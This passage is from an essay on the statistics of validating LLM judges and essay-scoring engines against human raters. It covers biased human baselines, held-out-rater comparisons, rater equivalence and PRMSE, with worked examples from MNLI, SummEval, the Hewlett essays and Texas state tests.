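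Other researchers borrow their human-human agreement figures from a different study. In *MindTailor*, Han, Cho and Bak (2026) use LLM judges to compare emotional-support replies to people who post about their problems on Reddit. One judge's agreement with humans was 0.64 on an exact measure and 0.74 on a looser, directional one. They compare these with human-human figures of 0.63 and 0.81 from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues that helped to establish LLM judging. Two people may agree much more or much less often about emotional support than the annotators in that paper did about their own material.

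Han and colleagues' own data suggest that it could be much less. Five evaluators with graduate training in psychology rated replies on several scales, and the reliability of their averaged ratings was 0.645. If all five rated each reply, the Spearman-Brown formula run backwards gives a single evaluator a reliability of only

$$\frac{0.645}{5 - 4 \times 0.645} = 0.27.$$

Rating on a scale and choosing between two replies are different tasks, so this doesn't convert into an agreement rate. But it suggests that 0.81 is a demanding standard for this material, and the judge's shortfall on the directional measure may be due more to the borrowed baseline than to the judge.

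*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse to help with scientific misconduct, contains the most informative of these validations. Three people labelled 1,000 responses. The two LLM judges had kappas of 0.857 and 0.868 against the human consensus, and 0.804 to 0.922 against individual annotators. Pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.852 to 0.894. These figures let a reader compare judge-human agreement directly with agreement between humans, and the judges agree with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agree with each other. The consensus figures fall in the middle of the judges' range against individual annotators, so the combined label gave these judges no obvious advantage. Any advantage would probably have been small, because the rule for independent errors allows a gain of only about 0.05 when humans agree this well.

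Agreement between AI judges is easier to measure than agreement with humans, but it doesn't show whether the judges are right. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, measure how often chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. Besides checking their judge against humans, they replaced it with two models from other companies and found that the ranking of 26 chatbots barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. This is good evidence for the ranking, but the violation rates could still be too high or too low, because the judges could all be too strict and still rank the chatbots in the same order.

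How researchers estimate the human figure can decide whether models or humans appear to do better. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched experts' labels on 60 percent of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. Suppose, for illustration, that each label was the majority of three experts. If 77 percent were the rate at which an outside expert matches that majority, the 17-point gap would be a fair comparison. If it were the rate at which two experts agree, an outsider would match the majority about 83 percent of the time, and the model would be further behind. If it were the rate at which the three experts match a majority that includes their own votes, an outsider would match the majority only 56 percent of the time, and the model would be slightly ahead. In that case the 77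 percent would be close to worthless as a baseline, because three people tossing coins would score 75 percent.

### What a prompted judge cannot learn

The Hewlett engines could learn the states' habit of taking the higher score, but this problem mostly does not arise for a language model that works from written instructions, because it has seen no resolved scores. Unless the prompt mentions the rule, the model has no way to learn that the label leans upward. It should still gain from the reduced noise in a combined label, as any competent grader does.

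A majority vote doesn't favor either label by design, so a judge has less of a rule to learn from it. The "both must flag it" rule favors leaving items unflagged, and a judge could learn that if its developers fine-tuned it on combined labels. Developers who rewrite the prompt until the judge agrees with a panel have also fitted it to that panel's habits, and they need fresh items for the final test.

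Examples in the prompt can also introduce the distortion. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four commercial models grade student work from Massachusetts state tests. Each prompt contained the state's rubric and sample answers at different score points. The models agreed substantially with human raters in mathematics and science, but results in English were more mixed. Sample answers show a model how a state applies its scale. If a state used the higher of two scores as the official score and picked its samples by official score, the samples would pass on some of the upward shift.

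The shift would be a small part of what the model learned. In their review of earlier work, Tian and colleagues cite quadratic weighted kappas of 0.61 to 0.86 for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, but only 0.02 to 0.33 for models without fine-tuning or examples. Learning the higher-of-two rule added about 0.03 in the earlier example, so most of the improvement must come from learning what the scale means.

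This affects how to read studies in which language models score the Hewlett essays. Some of these studies need no human baseline. Jiao and colleagues, for example, only compared two ways of scoring set 6. But a claim that a model scores as well as a person does need one. The usual standard, which Tian and colleagues trace to a 2013 paper by Ramineni and Williamson, is that a program should agree with humans at least as well as humans agree with each other. Researchers who apply this standard to the Hewlett essays will usually take the official resolved score as the target and the agreement between H1 and H2 as the level of agreement to reach, which is the comparison Perelman objected to.

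Whether that benchmark is fair to a prompted model depends on the essay set and the measure. In sets 3 to 6, it is about right on quadratic weighted kappa, as it was for an uninformed third rater. A model fine-tuned on the resolved scores should be held to a slightly higher benchmark. On exact agreement, a prompted model may look worse than it is because it has no reason to favour the higher score.

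In the sets where the official score is a sum, the usual benchmark is too low for correlation and too high for exact agreement. This applies to any model, prompted or trained, as it did to the 2012 engines. Only set 2, where the official score comes from one rater, needs no correction.

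## Does overall agreement hide failures on the cases humans find clear?

A single agreement figure combines items that human labellers agree on with items that divide them. Disagreement on the second kind lowers the human-human figure, so a judge that fails on some of the clear items could still match it. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Beyond Correlation* that this happens in practice. They wrote that a machine can match or beat the human-human figure without tracking human judgement when human labels are noisy, but falls well behind when the labels are consistent.

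Elangovan and colleagues tested this on four datasets. SNLI and MNLI each contain about 10,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, five people decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In SummEval, three experts rated 1,600 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. In MT-Bench, at least three people chose the better of two chatbot answers. The researchers grouped the items by the share of human labels that matched the majority (or the median, for ratings) and compared humans and machines within each group. The table gives results for the "matched" half of MNLI, where the machine label is the majority of 20 answers from Claude Sonnet 3.

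| Items | Share of items | α between humans | α, machine and human majority | Machine matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five humans agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Overall the machine looks as good as a person, but it is 0.17 behind on the items where the humans are unanimous and 0.33 ahead on the most disputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues reasoned that a machine that truly approximated the human majority would show no gap on the unanimous items.

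### Three people tossing coins

They simulated pairs of human labels and added a labeller that guesses at random, to show how disputed items can make a machine look better than it is. When two humans disagree on a yes-or-no item, their agreement with each other is zero, but the guess has to match one of them, so the random labeller can't do worse than the humans. If the data contain enough of these items, the random labeller appears to agree with people more than people agree with each other.

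This is an extreme case for a whole benchmark. The guesser matches any one human half the time on yes-or-no items, so it beats the human agreement rate overall only if the humans disagree on more than half of them, which is worse than chance. But it is bound to beat that rate on a group of items chosen because humans disagreed.

The example also counts against the test that Elangovan and colleagues used. Suppose that all three labellers toss coins, with two serving as the panel and the third as the machine. Any two of them agree half the time. If we sort the items by whether the panel agreed, the panel's agreement is 100 percent on the "clear" items and zero on the "disputed" ones, while the machine matches each panel member half the time in both groups. The machine's agreement with the panel members therefore equals their agreement with each other overall, but is lower on the clear items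 and higher on the disputed ones. The MNLI table shows the same pattern, yet here the machine is interchangeable with the other two labellers.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "double dipping", because the same human ratings both sort the items and supply the human baseline. The judge's scores are not used in the sorting. On unanimous items the panel's α is 1.00 by definition, and no outside rater, human or machine, could be expected to match it.

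### A human outside the panel

A fair human comparison for the machine is a person whose label was not used to decide which items count as clear. Elangovan and colleagues plotted the human majority's agreement with "another human annotator", but this annotator seems to have been a member of the panel. In their tables for SummEval and MT-Bench, whenever the panel is unanimous, each judge agrees with this annotator exactly as well as with the panel's label, and an outsider would surely have disagreed with the panel at least once. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which two people who took no part in making the reference work from the same instructions as the model.

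MNLI has no such pair, but its five labels allow the next best thing. Hold out one person at a time and sort the items by the other four. The published shares are enough to work out the result. Items on which all five agree supply only matches. Items that split four to one supply a mismatch one time in five, when the person held out is the dissenter. So when the other four are unanimous, the held-out human matches them with probability

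$$\frac{0.58}{0.58 + 0.25/5} = 0.92.$$

Weighting the machine's match rates in the same way gives

$$\frac{0.58 \times 0.89 + 0.05 \times 0.78}{0.63} = 0.88.$$

The same method covers items on which the other four split three to one. The next table gives newly calculated results for both halves of MNLI and for SNLI.

| Dataset | Four unanimous: human | Four unanimous: machine | Three to one: human | Three to one: machine |
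|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 92% | 88% | 76% | 74% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 93% | 89% | 77% | 74% |
| SNLI | 91% | 80% | 79% | 73% |

In the matched half of MNLI, the machine's shortfall on clear items drops from 11 percentage points to 4. In SNLI it drops from 20 to 11. The selection therefore produced more than half of the MNLI shortfall and a little under half of the SNLI one, and the remaining shortfall is real. The machine also loses its lead on disputed items, where a held-out human does better by two to six points.

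A fair baseline would have shown this without sorting the items. The 0.70 in the top row of the MNLI table is the agreement between individual humans, while the 0.72 is the machine's agreement with a human majority. The Hewlett study has the same mismatch. If ties among the other four humans count as half a match, a held-out human matches their majority on about 84.5 percent of all items. With three roughly equally common labels, that corresponds to an α of about 0.77, which is 0.05 higher than the machine's.

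### Held-out coders in political science

Nakamura and colleagues used a held-out human from the start and tested much newer models. They set aside each of their three coders in turn, called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, and measured how often each model matched the coder set aside. In the seven studies with more reliable coding, the 13 models averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the other seven, they averaged 0.81 and 0.65.

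The held-out human's own figure on clear texts follows from the number of unanimous and split texts. In the more reliable studies the coders were unanimous on 565 texts and split on 135. A unanimous text counts as clear three times, once for each coder set aside, and always gives a match. A split text counts as clear once, when the dissenter is the one set aside, and gives a mismatch. The human figure is

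$$\frac{3 \times 565}{3 \times 565 + 135} = 0.93,$$

or 0.92 if each study has equal weight. The models are about three points behind. In the less reliable studies the human figure is 0.84, or 0.81 with equal weights, so on the second reckoning there is no gap at all. The model averages also include the weak Mistral-7B.

This design provides no human figure to compare with the 0.66 on ambiguous texts. If two coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third must agree with exactly one of them, so human agreement is 50 percent by construction, and showing whether 0.66 is good would require a fourth coder.

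Nakamura and colleagues also ran a small check that sorted texts by how much the models disagreed, rather than how much the humans did. They asked five political scientists with doctorates in the relevant areas to label texts from two of the studies. On the 20 texts where the models agreed most, the experts agreed with each other 93 percent of the time, with the models 89.5 percent and with the three coders 90 percent. On the 20 where the models agreed least, those figures fell to 60, 56 and 55.5 percent. The samples are small, but the experts' labels weren't used to choose the texts, and in both groups the models agreed with the experts about as often as the coders did.

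### Software engineering, with older and newer judges

He and colleagues reanalysed three benchmarks of human ratings, covering summaries of computer code, the messages that programmers attach to their changes, and the readability of code. They compared each judge with the median human rating, and each human with the median of the others. By this measure, the best judge from each original study (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large) scored lower overall than the humans.

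Some of the judges still appeared to beat people on contested items, so He and colleagues scored one human rater as if that person were the machine and let the remaining raters decide which items were contested. On code summaries, this human showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo in judging whether a summary covered the content. On the programmers' messages, using the matched baseline was enough to reduce GPT-4's lead in judging how well a message explained the reason for a change.

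For code summaries, they also report that GPT-4-turbo was significantly worse than the humans on unanimous items, for every criterion. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the unanimous items are those on which the three human raters agreed, and the same raters supplied the human baseline, so it had to be 1.00. GPT-4-turbo's shortfall across all items doesn't have this problem.

Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges on these benchmarks. This is a little surprising given how much the models have improved at almost everything else. Perhaps people agree too little about conciseness or readability for a more capable model to match their ratings much better. The nine students who rated readability had an α of only 0.23 with one another.

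Low human agreement doesn't always make AI judges look better. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that five models, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse relative to humans on the criteria where people agreed less when rating answers to questions about culture. On the quality of the answer, individual humans correlated at 0.47 with one another, and the judges reached 88 percent of that. On two more subjective criteria, the humans correlated at only about 0.36, and the judges reached 58 and 66 percent of that. All these comparisons pair individual scores, with no combined labels or sorting. In the political-science tasks, however, the models were slightly ahead of single coders where the coders agreed least. Much of the apparent advantage machines get from low human agreement comes from combining labels or selecting items.

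### The failures that remain

The machine's remaining errors on clear items could still matter more than the same number of human errors, because the machine repeats its errors, while human errors would average out. Claude Sonnet 3's repeated answers on the unanimous MNLI items agreed with each other at an α of 0.97.

Some of these errors are plain. In one example from Elangovan and colleagues, three women in dress suits walk by a building. All five humans said it follows that three women are travelling by foot, but Llama 3.1 8B answered every time that one can't tell. Other cases look more like a difference in instructions. Given a sentence about two women embracing, the humans all said it contradicts "The men are fighting outside a deli", presumably because they took both sentences to describe one scene. Llama again answered that one can't tell, which is correct in strict logic. Its prompt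 came from an earlier test of logical reasoning, and the question in it was whether the second sentence was "logically false". Elangovan and colleagues did not try to tune the prompt, so it may account for part of the gap in SNLI.

On SummEval, Mistral Large 2 failed in a way that neither selection nor instructions easily explain. It never gave a summary 1 for coherence and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24 percent of the summaries. People agree most at the ends of a scale, so a judge that keeps to the middle gets the clearest cases wrong. Mistral put the summaries on which the experts were unanimous in roughly the right order but gave them the wrong scores. Its rank correlation with the experts was 0.62 on these summaries, compared with 0.56 on all of them, but its α was only 0.35, compared with 0.49.

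The MT-Bench results are too limited to add much. For one pair of chatbots, the humans were unanimous on 26 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 85 percent of these. The α was still −0.05 because the humans nearly always preferred the same chatbot.

When people agree on nearly everything, overall agreement with them is enough to identify a bad judge. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from a very small language model, and their scores correlated at 0.97 on average. Two judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, correlated with the human average at only 0.28 and 0.34, though each gave the same score in three repeated runs for more than 90 percent of the answers. Both judges are old and small, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

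### Two panels, one set of summaries

Sorting by human agreement assumes that the panel is measuring the right thing. Results on SummEval cast doubt on that. Narayanan's judge, the largest of six Qwen2.5 models, agreed fairly well with the experts but hardly at all with the five crowdworkers who rated the same summaries. From the smallest model to the largest, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05.

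Each crowdworker still correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. The summaries came from 16 systems, which had each summarised the same 100 articles, so Narayanan could separate the effect of the system from the effect of the article. Differences between systems accounted for 18 to 34 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings and about 1 percent of the variation in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. Differences between articles accounted for 11 to 16 percent of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, against 6 percent by chance. The crowdworkers were apparently responding to something about the articles, perhaps the subject or how easy they were to follow. A benchmark for ranking systems can't use such ratings, even if they are consistent.

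A correction for rater noise can't reveal this, because it only divides a correlation by the square root of the reference's reliability. For coherence, the experts' average had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowdworkers' had 0.83, so the judge's two correlations become

$$\frac{0.568}{\sqrt{0.79}} = 0.64 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.030}{\sqrt{0.83}} = 0.03.$$

These are estimates of how the judge would correlate with the average rating of infinitely many experts, or of infinitely many crowdworkers. Adding more crowdworkers of the same kind would measure the same thing more precisely. Reliability depends only on how well a panel's members agree with each other, so shared mistakes raise it as much as shared insights. A researcher who had only the crowdworkers' ratings would see a reliable reference and conclude that the judge was useless.

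Sorting the summaries by how well the crowdworkers agreed wouldn't have helped that researcher either, because a summary counts as clear whenever the crowdworkers give it the same score, whatever the experts think of it.

The experts rated the summaries in two rounds and could see each other's first scores in the second. Their α rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. The crowdworkers rated once, without seeing anyone else's scores. Some of the experts' unanimity must therefore come from the procedure, which makes it even harder for an outsider to match their panel on the "clear" summaries. Narayanan doesn't claim that either panel is right or that the crowdworkers were careless.

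Nobody has repeated this comparison with a current model. A stronger judge would probably move closer to the experts, but it couldn't come close to both panels, because the panels hardly correlate with each other (0.04 for coherence). If a judge reached 0.89 with the experts, the most that their reliability allows, its correlation with the crowdworkers could be at most

$$0.89 \times 0.04 + \sqrt{(1-0.89^2)(1-0.04^2)} = 0.49.$$

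## Which reference and which human baseline make a fair comparison?

A fair comparison tests the machine and a human against the same reference, which must be made without that human's scores. Several designs meet this condition, using one rater's opinion, an estimate of the true score or the official score as the reference. The right choice depends on how the machine will be used.

### One rater at a time

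*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, by Paul Resnick and three colleagues, separates two groups of people that validation studies often mix up: an evaluation panel, whose labels form the reference, and a benchmark panel, whose answers are compared with the machine's. Both the machine's answers and the benchmark panel's must be scored against the same evaluation panel. Resnick and colleagues warn against comparing a machine's correlation with the majority of all the raters to one human's correlation with another, which is much the same mismatch that Perelman found in the Hewlett study.

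The right design for an evaluation panel depends on whether there is an objectively right answer and whether mistakes on obvious cases are worse than other mistakes. A tumour is either there or not, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is funny. A missed tumour harms the patient equally whether it was easy or hard to see, but a hospital may be in more trouble for missing one that nine radiologists in ten would have caught. If there is no objective answer, or if obvious mistakes are worse, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the machine against each rater separately and averaging the results.

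They reject majority votes in these settings because a vote hides how divided opinion is. Suppose 60 percent of people would call a certain kind of comment abusive, and a classifier always flags it. The classifier agrees with 60 percent of people, but it matches the majority of three raters 65 percent of the time and the majority of a large enough panel nearly always.

Scoring against a majority vote can also rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose 95 percent of people agree on half the items and opinion splits 55 to 45 on the rest. Classifier A gives the popular answer on every clear item and the unpopular one on every split item. Classifier B gives the popular answer on 80 percent of the clear items and on all the split ones. Classifier A agrees with a randomly chosen person 70 percent of the time, and B does so 66 percent of the time. Against the majority vote of a very large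 panel, however, A scores 50 percent and B 90 percent.

Scoring against single raters doesn't remove the machine's advantage from consistency, so it helps to know how many human raters it takes to match the machine's score. Resnick and colleagues call this number the machine's rater equivalence. They set one rater aside as the reference, combine the labels of one, two or more of the others, and plot each panel's score against its size. The rater equivalence is the panel size at which this "power curve" reaches the machine's score. A value of 1.96 means the machine matches a panel with two raters on 96 percent of the items and one on the rest.

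For scores on a scale, the algebra from the essay data gives the curve directly. If raters correlate at $\rho$ with each other and the machine correlates at $m$ with each of them, its rater equivalence is

$$k = \frac{m^2(1-\rho)}{\rho\,(\rho - m^2)}.$$

When $\rho$ is 0.75, a machine with $m = 0.75$ is worth one rater. At 0.80 it is worth 1.9 raters, and at 0.85 it is worth 8.8. As $m$ nears its limit of 0.87, each additional rater corresponds to a smaller increase in $m$, so a small error in $m$ can change the answer by several raters.

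One of their case studies shows the same sensitivity. Jigsaw, a Google unit, built a classifier that estimates the probability that a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack. Between 10 and 20 people had labelled each comment. On a random sample of 2,000 comments, the classifier was equivalent to 4.24 raters before its probabilities were adjusted and 7.63 after. The confidence interval was wide because the score fell on a flat part of the curve. The classifier's developers had used the majority label of ten raters as the reference and found that the classifier did better than three people and worse than five. Resnick and colleagues attribute the difference to the change of reference and to a different sample of comments.

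The result also depends on how the researcher combines the benchmark panel's labels, because combining them badly makes the machine look better. Another case study treated Reddit votes as a prediction of which of two images people would prefer. The votes predicted as well as 2.39 raters when the human panel's prediction came from a formula that learns, from other items, how often the next person agrees with the people so far. They predicted as well as 11.41 raters when the panel's prediction came from the raw share of its labels. After a single label, the raw share predicts the next one with near certainty, and the scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

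The method does not cover cases where the truth is objective but unobserved and all mistakes count the same. Resnick and colleagues prove that in such cases no finite panel of raters is guaranteed to give classifiers the right scores, or even to rank them in the right order. In one of their examples, a classifier is right 99 percent of the time, while raters recognise 80 percent of the positive items and 70 percent of the negative ones. The classifier agrees with a single rater 74 percent of the time and with the majority of five raters 88 percent of the time. In another example, one classifier is right on 74 percent of items and its competitor on 64 percent. The better classifier leads by less than a tenth of a point when scored against single raters, but trails by about two tenths when scored against the majority of three.

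Shared mistakes are the more serious problem. If human labels are right 90 percent of the time, a perfect classifier matches them on 90 percent of items. A classifier that is right only 80 percent of the time but repeats all the raters' errors also matches them on 90 percent, so agreement figures can't distinguish the two.

Resnick and colleagues think such cases are uncommon, since a truth that nobody can observe is usually a matter of opinion. LLM judges may be an exception. When a judge decides whether an agent's answer is correct, as in AMA-Bench, there is usually a right answer, and each marking error moves the benchmark's average by the same amount. For such cases, Resnick and colleagues recommend establishing the true answers for at least a sample and testing both the judge and the humans against them, which seems right.

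### Agreement with the true score

For scores on a scale, a machine's average squared error is larger against individual raters than against their average, by exactly the variance of the raters' scores. Resnick and colleagues say the two errors are equal, which is slightly wrong. The extra error is the same for every machine, so it can't change a ranking, but it makes any machine look worse on essays that the raters scored inconsistently.

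Testing specialists have a measure that removes this noise, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},$$

where $M$ is the machine's score and $T$ the true score. It is 1 for a machine that reproduces true scores exactly and 0 for one that does no better than giving every essay the average.

Nobody can observe $T$, but essays that two people have scored contain enough information to estimate both parts of the fraction. Each rater's score is the true score plus an error, so the true score cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Half the average squared difference between the raters is therefore the variance of one rater's error:

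$$V_e = \tfrac{1}{2}E[(H_1-H_2)^2].$$

The average of two raters, $\bar H$, carries half that error variance. Subtracting it gives

$$E[(M-T)^2] = E[(M-\bar H)^2] - \tfrac{1}{2}V_e, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(T) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar H) - \tfrac{1}{2}V_e.$$

If two raters' scores each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.75, their average squared difference is 0.50, so $V_e$ is 0.25 and the true scores have a variance of 0.75. If the machine's average squared distance from the raters' average is 0.275, its average squared distance from the true scores is 0.275 − 0.25/2 = 0.15, and its PRMSE is 1 − 0.15/0.75 = 0.80. Without the correction, it would be 0.69.

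Studies that report PRMSE often leave out a human baseline on the same scale, though it is easy to calculate. In this example, a single rater has a PRMSE of 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 0.67, and the average of two raters has 0.83. So the machine does better than one rater and slightly worse than the average of two. However, PRMSE favours a machine that pulls its scores towards the middle, as fitted engines tend to do. Pulling the single rater's scores towards the middle by the best amount would raise their PRMSE from 0.67 to 0.75.

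Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on their simulated essays. They compared one machine, whose scores explained 80 percent of the variation in true scores, with pairs of raters of varying quality. The uncorrected figure ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82. They also assigned 25 machines to different pairs of raters, as happens when each study has its own data. PRMSE ranked the machines correctly. Subtracting the human-human figure, the usual way to allow for noisy raters, ranked some nearly perfect machines below middling ones.

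For the correction, Loukina and colleagues recommend double-scoring at least 1,000 randomly chosen responses, or perhaps 500 if the raters' scores correlate above 0.65. The number of double-scored responses matters, not their share of the data. With 100 double-scored responses and the noisiest raters, the estimates varied by more than a full point, and some were above 1, which is impossible for the true value.

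PRMSE also assumes that rater errors are random, average out to zero and are unrelated to the essay. A second rater who can see the first score breaks that assumption. Like any correction for rater noise, PRMSE does not protect against choosing the wrong panel.

Tian and colleagues used PRMSE to evaluate their language-model graders on Massachusetts state tests. GPT-5 scored 0.946 on mathematics but only 0.231 on written expression. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.941 on reading comprehension and 0.668 on written expression. Each figure is based on 110 to 310 responses, far fewer than Loukina and colleagues advise, and Tian and colleagues don't say how they estimated the rater error.

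We can roughly recover the size of the correction from the published errors of the four models tested. On 113 reading comprehension responses, the correction seems to have raised Claude Sonnet 4 from about 0.81 to 0.94. I trust the gap between that 0.94 and GPT-5's 0.231 on a different task more than the second decimal of either figure, because no plausible rater noise could explain a difference that large.

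### Holding out a human

Tests designed for LLM judges mostly check something narrower, whether the judge could replace one of the annotators. Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that needs only a modest set of labelled examples. It leaves out each human in turn and scores both that person and the judge by the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same answer. A statistical test then checks whether the judge did as well as that person, and the "winning rate" summarises the results across annotators. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets and found that some could sometimes replace people.

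The person and the judge are compared with the same reference, and neither contributed to it, so this is a proper third-rater comparison. But the method needs enough items per annotator. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a paper on structuring how language models reason, 288 people rated only ten pairs of texts each, which left the tests for individual annotators too weak to use. The paper relies instead on the "advantage probability", the share of cases in which the judge matches or exceeds the excluded human.

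That share is easy to misread because ties count in the judge's favour. If three annotators are each right 85 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, then by a new calculation a judge of the same accuracy matches or exceeds the excluded human on 90 percent of items. The figure is 86 percent for a judge that is right 78 percent of the time, and 69 percent for one that tosses a coin. The natural benchmark is therefore the share another human would get, which is well above one half.

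*AltRA-Test* (2026) drops the requirement that the same people label every item. It resamples the items, draws a few human labels for each, and replaces one of those labels with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement within the mixed panel is no more than a set margin below agreement within the all-human panel. About 100 items are often enough. Language models passed in about half of the real-world setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

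The margin needs care because the pairs of human labels reduce the judge's effect on the panel's agreement. In a panel of three, two of the three pairs include the judge. If the agreement measure averages over pairs, a judge that agrees with people 0.09 less than they agree with each other lowers the panel's figure by only 0.06. In a panel of five, the drop is less than 0.04.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, took a different approach. Three people at a time scored 1,994 answers to factual questions as wrong, partly right or right, and 54 language models did the same. A model first had to correlate at 0.80 or more with the average of the three human scores. Han and colleagues then calculated its average kappa with the individual humans and expressed the result as

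$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{model}} - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between humans. They called 23 models with $z$ between −1 and 1 "human-like", and four with $z$ above 1 "super-consistent".

The second step compares individuals with individuals, which is fair. The band around the human mean is much harder to interpret. Three annotators form only three pairs, so $\sigma$ is the spread of three numbers. It doesn't measure how much human raters in general vary, or how uncertain the kappas are. If the three pairs had agreed equally well, the band would have had zero width and no model could have counted as human-like.

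The centre of the band is also unclear. Han and colleagues give the human mean as 0.801, but their published $z$ values centre on about 0.78. If 0.801 is correct and $\sigma$ is between 0.02 and 0.03, as their results suggest, none of the four models is super-consistent, and only 11 to 16 of the 27 fall inside the band.

The first step is too lenient. If humans correlate with each other at about 0.80, another human should correlate at about 0.86 with the average of three humans. Ten of the 54 models reached 0.86, while 36 passed the threshold of 0.80.

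"Super-consistent" is a misleading name too, since the test measures a model's agreement with people, not whether it repeats its own answers. A judge with no random error could reach agreement of about 0.89 with each human, so a better judge would have a kappa above the human mean. Han and colleagues accept that their benchmark can't show whether such a model is more reliable or is oversimplifying. Answering that would require items with known answers.

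### Keeping the official score

The case for the official score starts from the weaknesses of single raters. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) notes that some raters are always harsh or lenient, some avoid the ends of the scale, and some drift over time. High-stakes tests therefore usually use more than one rater and adjudicate disagreements. The resulting official score is the best available evidence of the score a large panel would give, and it is also the score the student receives.

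An engine that replaces the whole scoring procedure should be compared with a second pair of raters, whose scores the state combines and adjudicates by its usual rule. The typical Hewlett engine failed this test in the summed sets.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that Texas used an engine to score 9.7 million answers to its reading and writing tests. The engine's score was final for about 72 percent of them. Human scores replaced the engine's on the rest, which included a random sample, unusual answers and answers the engine scored with low confidence.

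For short answers, the agency compared the engine with the final score and the humans with each other, as Shermis and Hamner had done. Averaged over 16 questions in the random sample, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.86 for the engine and 0.82 for the humans. Exact agreement was 87.1 percent for the engine and 84.8 percent for the humans. The two references differ less than in the Hewlett study, because only a quarter of these answers had a second reader and an expert scored an answer only when the two readers disagreed. Even so, if the expert is always right, another human compared with the final score would gain roughly 1.6 points of exact agreement from the expert's corrections, about two thirds of the engine's lead. The engine had also trained on about a quarter of the answers in this sample.

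A separate set of held-out answers avoids the training problem, but according to the Texas Education Agency, its set consisted mostly of answers on which two readers had agreed, which made the human figure "falsely high". The agency therefore took the human figure from the full sample but kept the engine's figure from the easier held-out set.

For essays, Texas adds two raters' scores, and the agency says there is no comparable human figure for the sum. Instead, it requires the engine's quadratic weighted kappa with the sum to reach 0.70, and the engine's mean score to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the mean official score. But the Spearman-Brown formula estimates how well a second pair of raters would agree with the first. The next table applies the formula to the agency's figures, averaged over eight essay questions with two scores each.

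| Essays | Two raters with each other | Second pair, estimated | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out sample | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Random sample | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The engine is slightly behind a second pair of human raters on the essays it had never seen and slightly ahead in the random sample. However, about a seventh of the random sample had been used to train the engine, and the estimate leaves out adjudication, which would help the human pair. The engine therefore seems close to a repeat of the human scoring procedure, and probably a little worse. That is a strong result, but meeting the 0.70 threshold doesn't show it, because a second pair would reach 0.70 even if individual raters correlated at only 0.54.

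### Matching the comparison to the decision

Someone who wants to replace one rater needs to know whether the machine agrees with the other raters as well as that rater does. To replace the whole procedure, they need a second run of it for comparison, which is expensive because each essay needs four ratings, plus adjudication. At levels of agreement like those in Texas, about 700 essays would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.03 between the machine and the second pair of raters.

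Ranking several judges on the same items needs no human baseline. Averaging the raters' scores doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every judge's correlation by the same number. Majority labels can change the ranking, so individual raters' labels are safer. If exactly one of two judges matches the rater on 15 percent of items, about 500 items give a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-point gap in agreement, and a two-point gap takes about 3,000. Judges tested on different datasets can't be ranked fairly without first correcting for rater noise.

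| Decision | Reference | Human baseline | Minimum data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one rater | Each of the other raters separately | The rater left out | At least two independent ratings per item; often about 100 items |
| Replace the whole procedure | Official score | A second set of raters under the same rule | Four ratings per essay, plus adjudication; about 700 essays for a gap of 0.03 |
| Rank judges on the same items | Single raters, or verified answers where they exist | None | One rating per item; about 500 items for a five-point gap |
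| Rank judges across datasets | Estimated true score | One rater's PRMSE | 1,000 double-scored items, or 500 if raters correlate above 0.65 |
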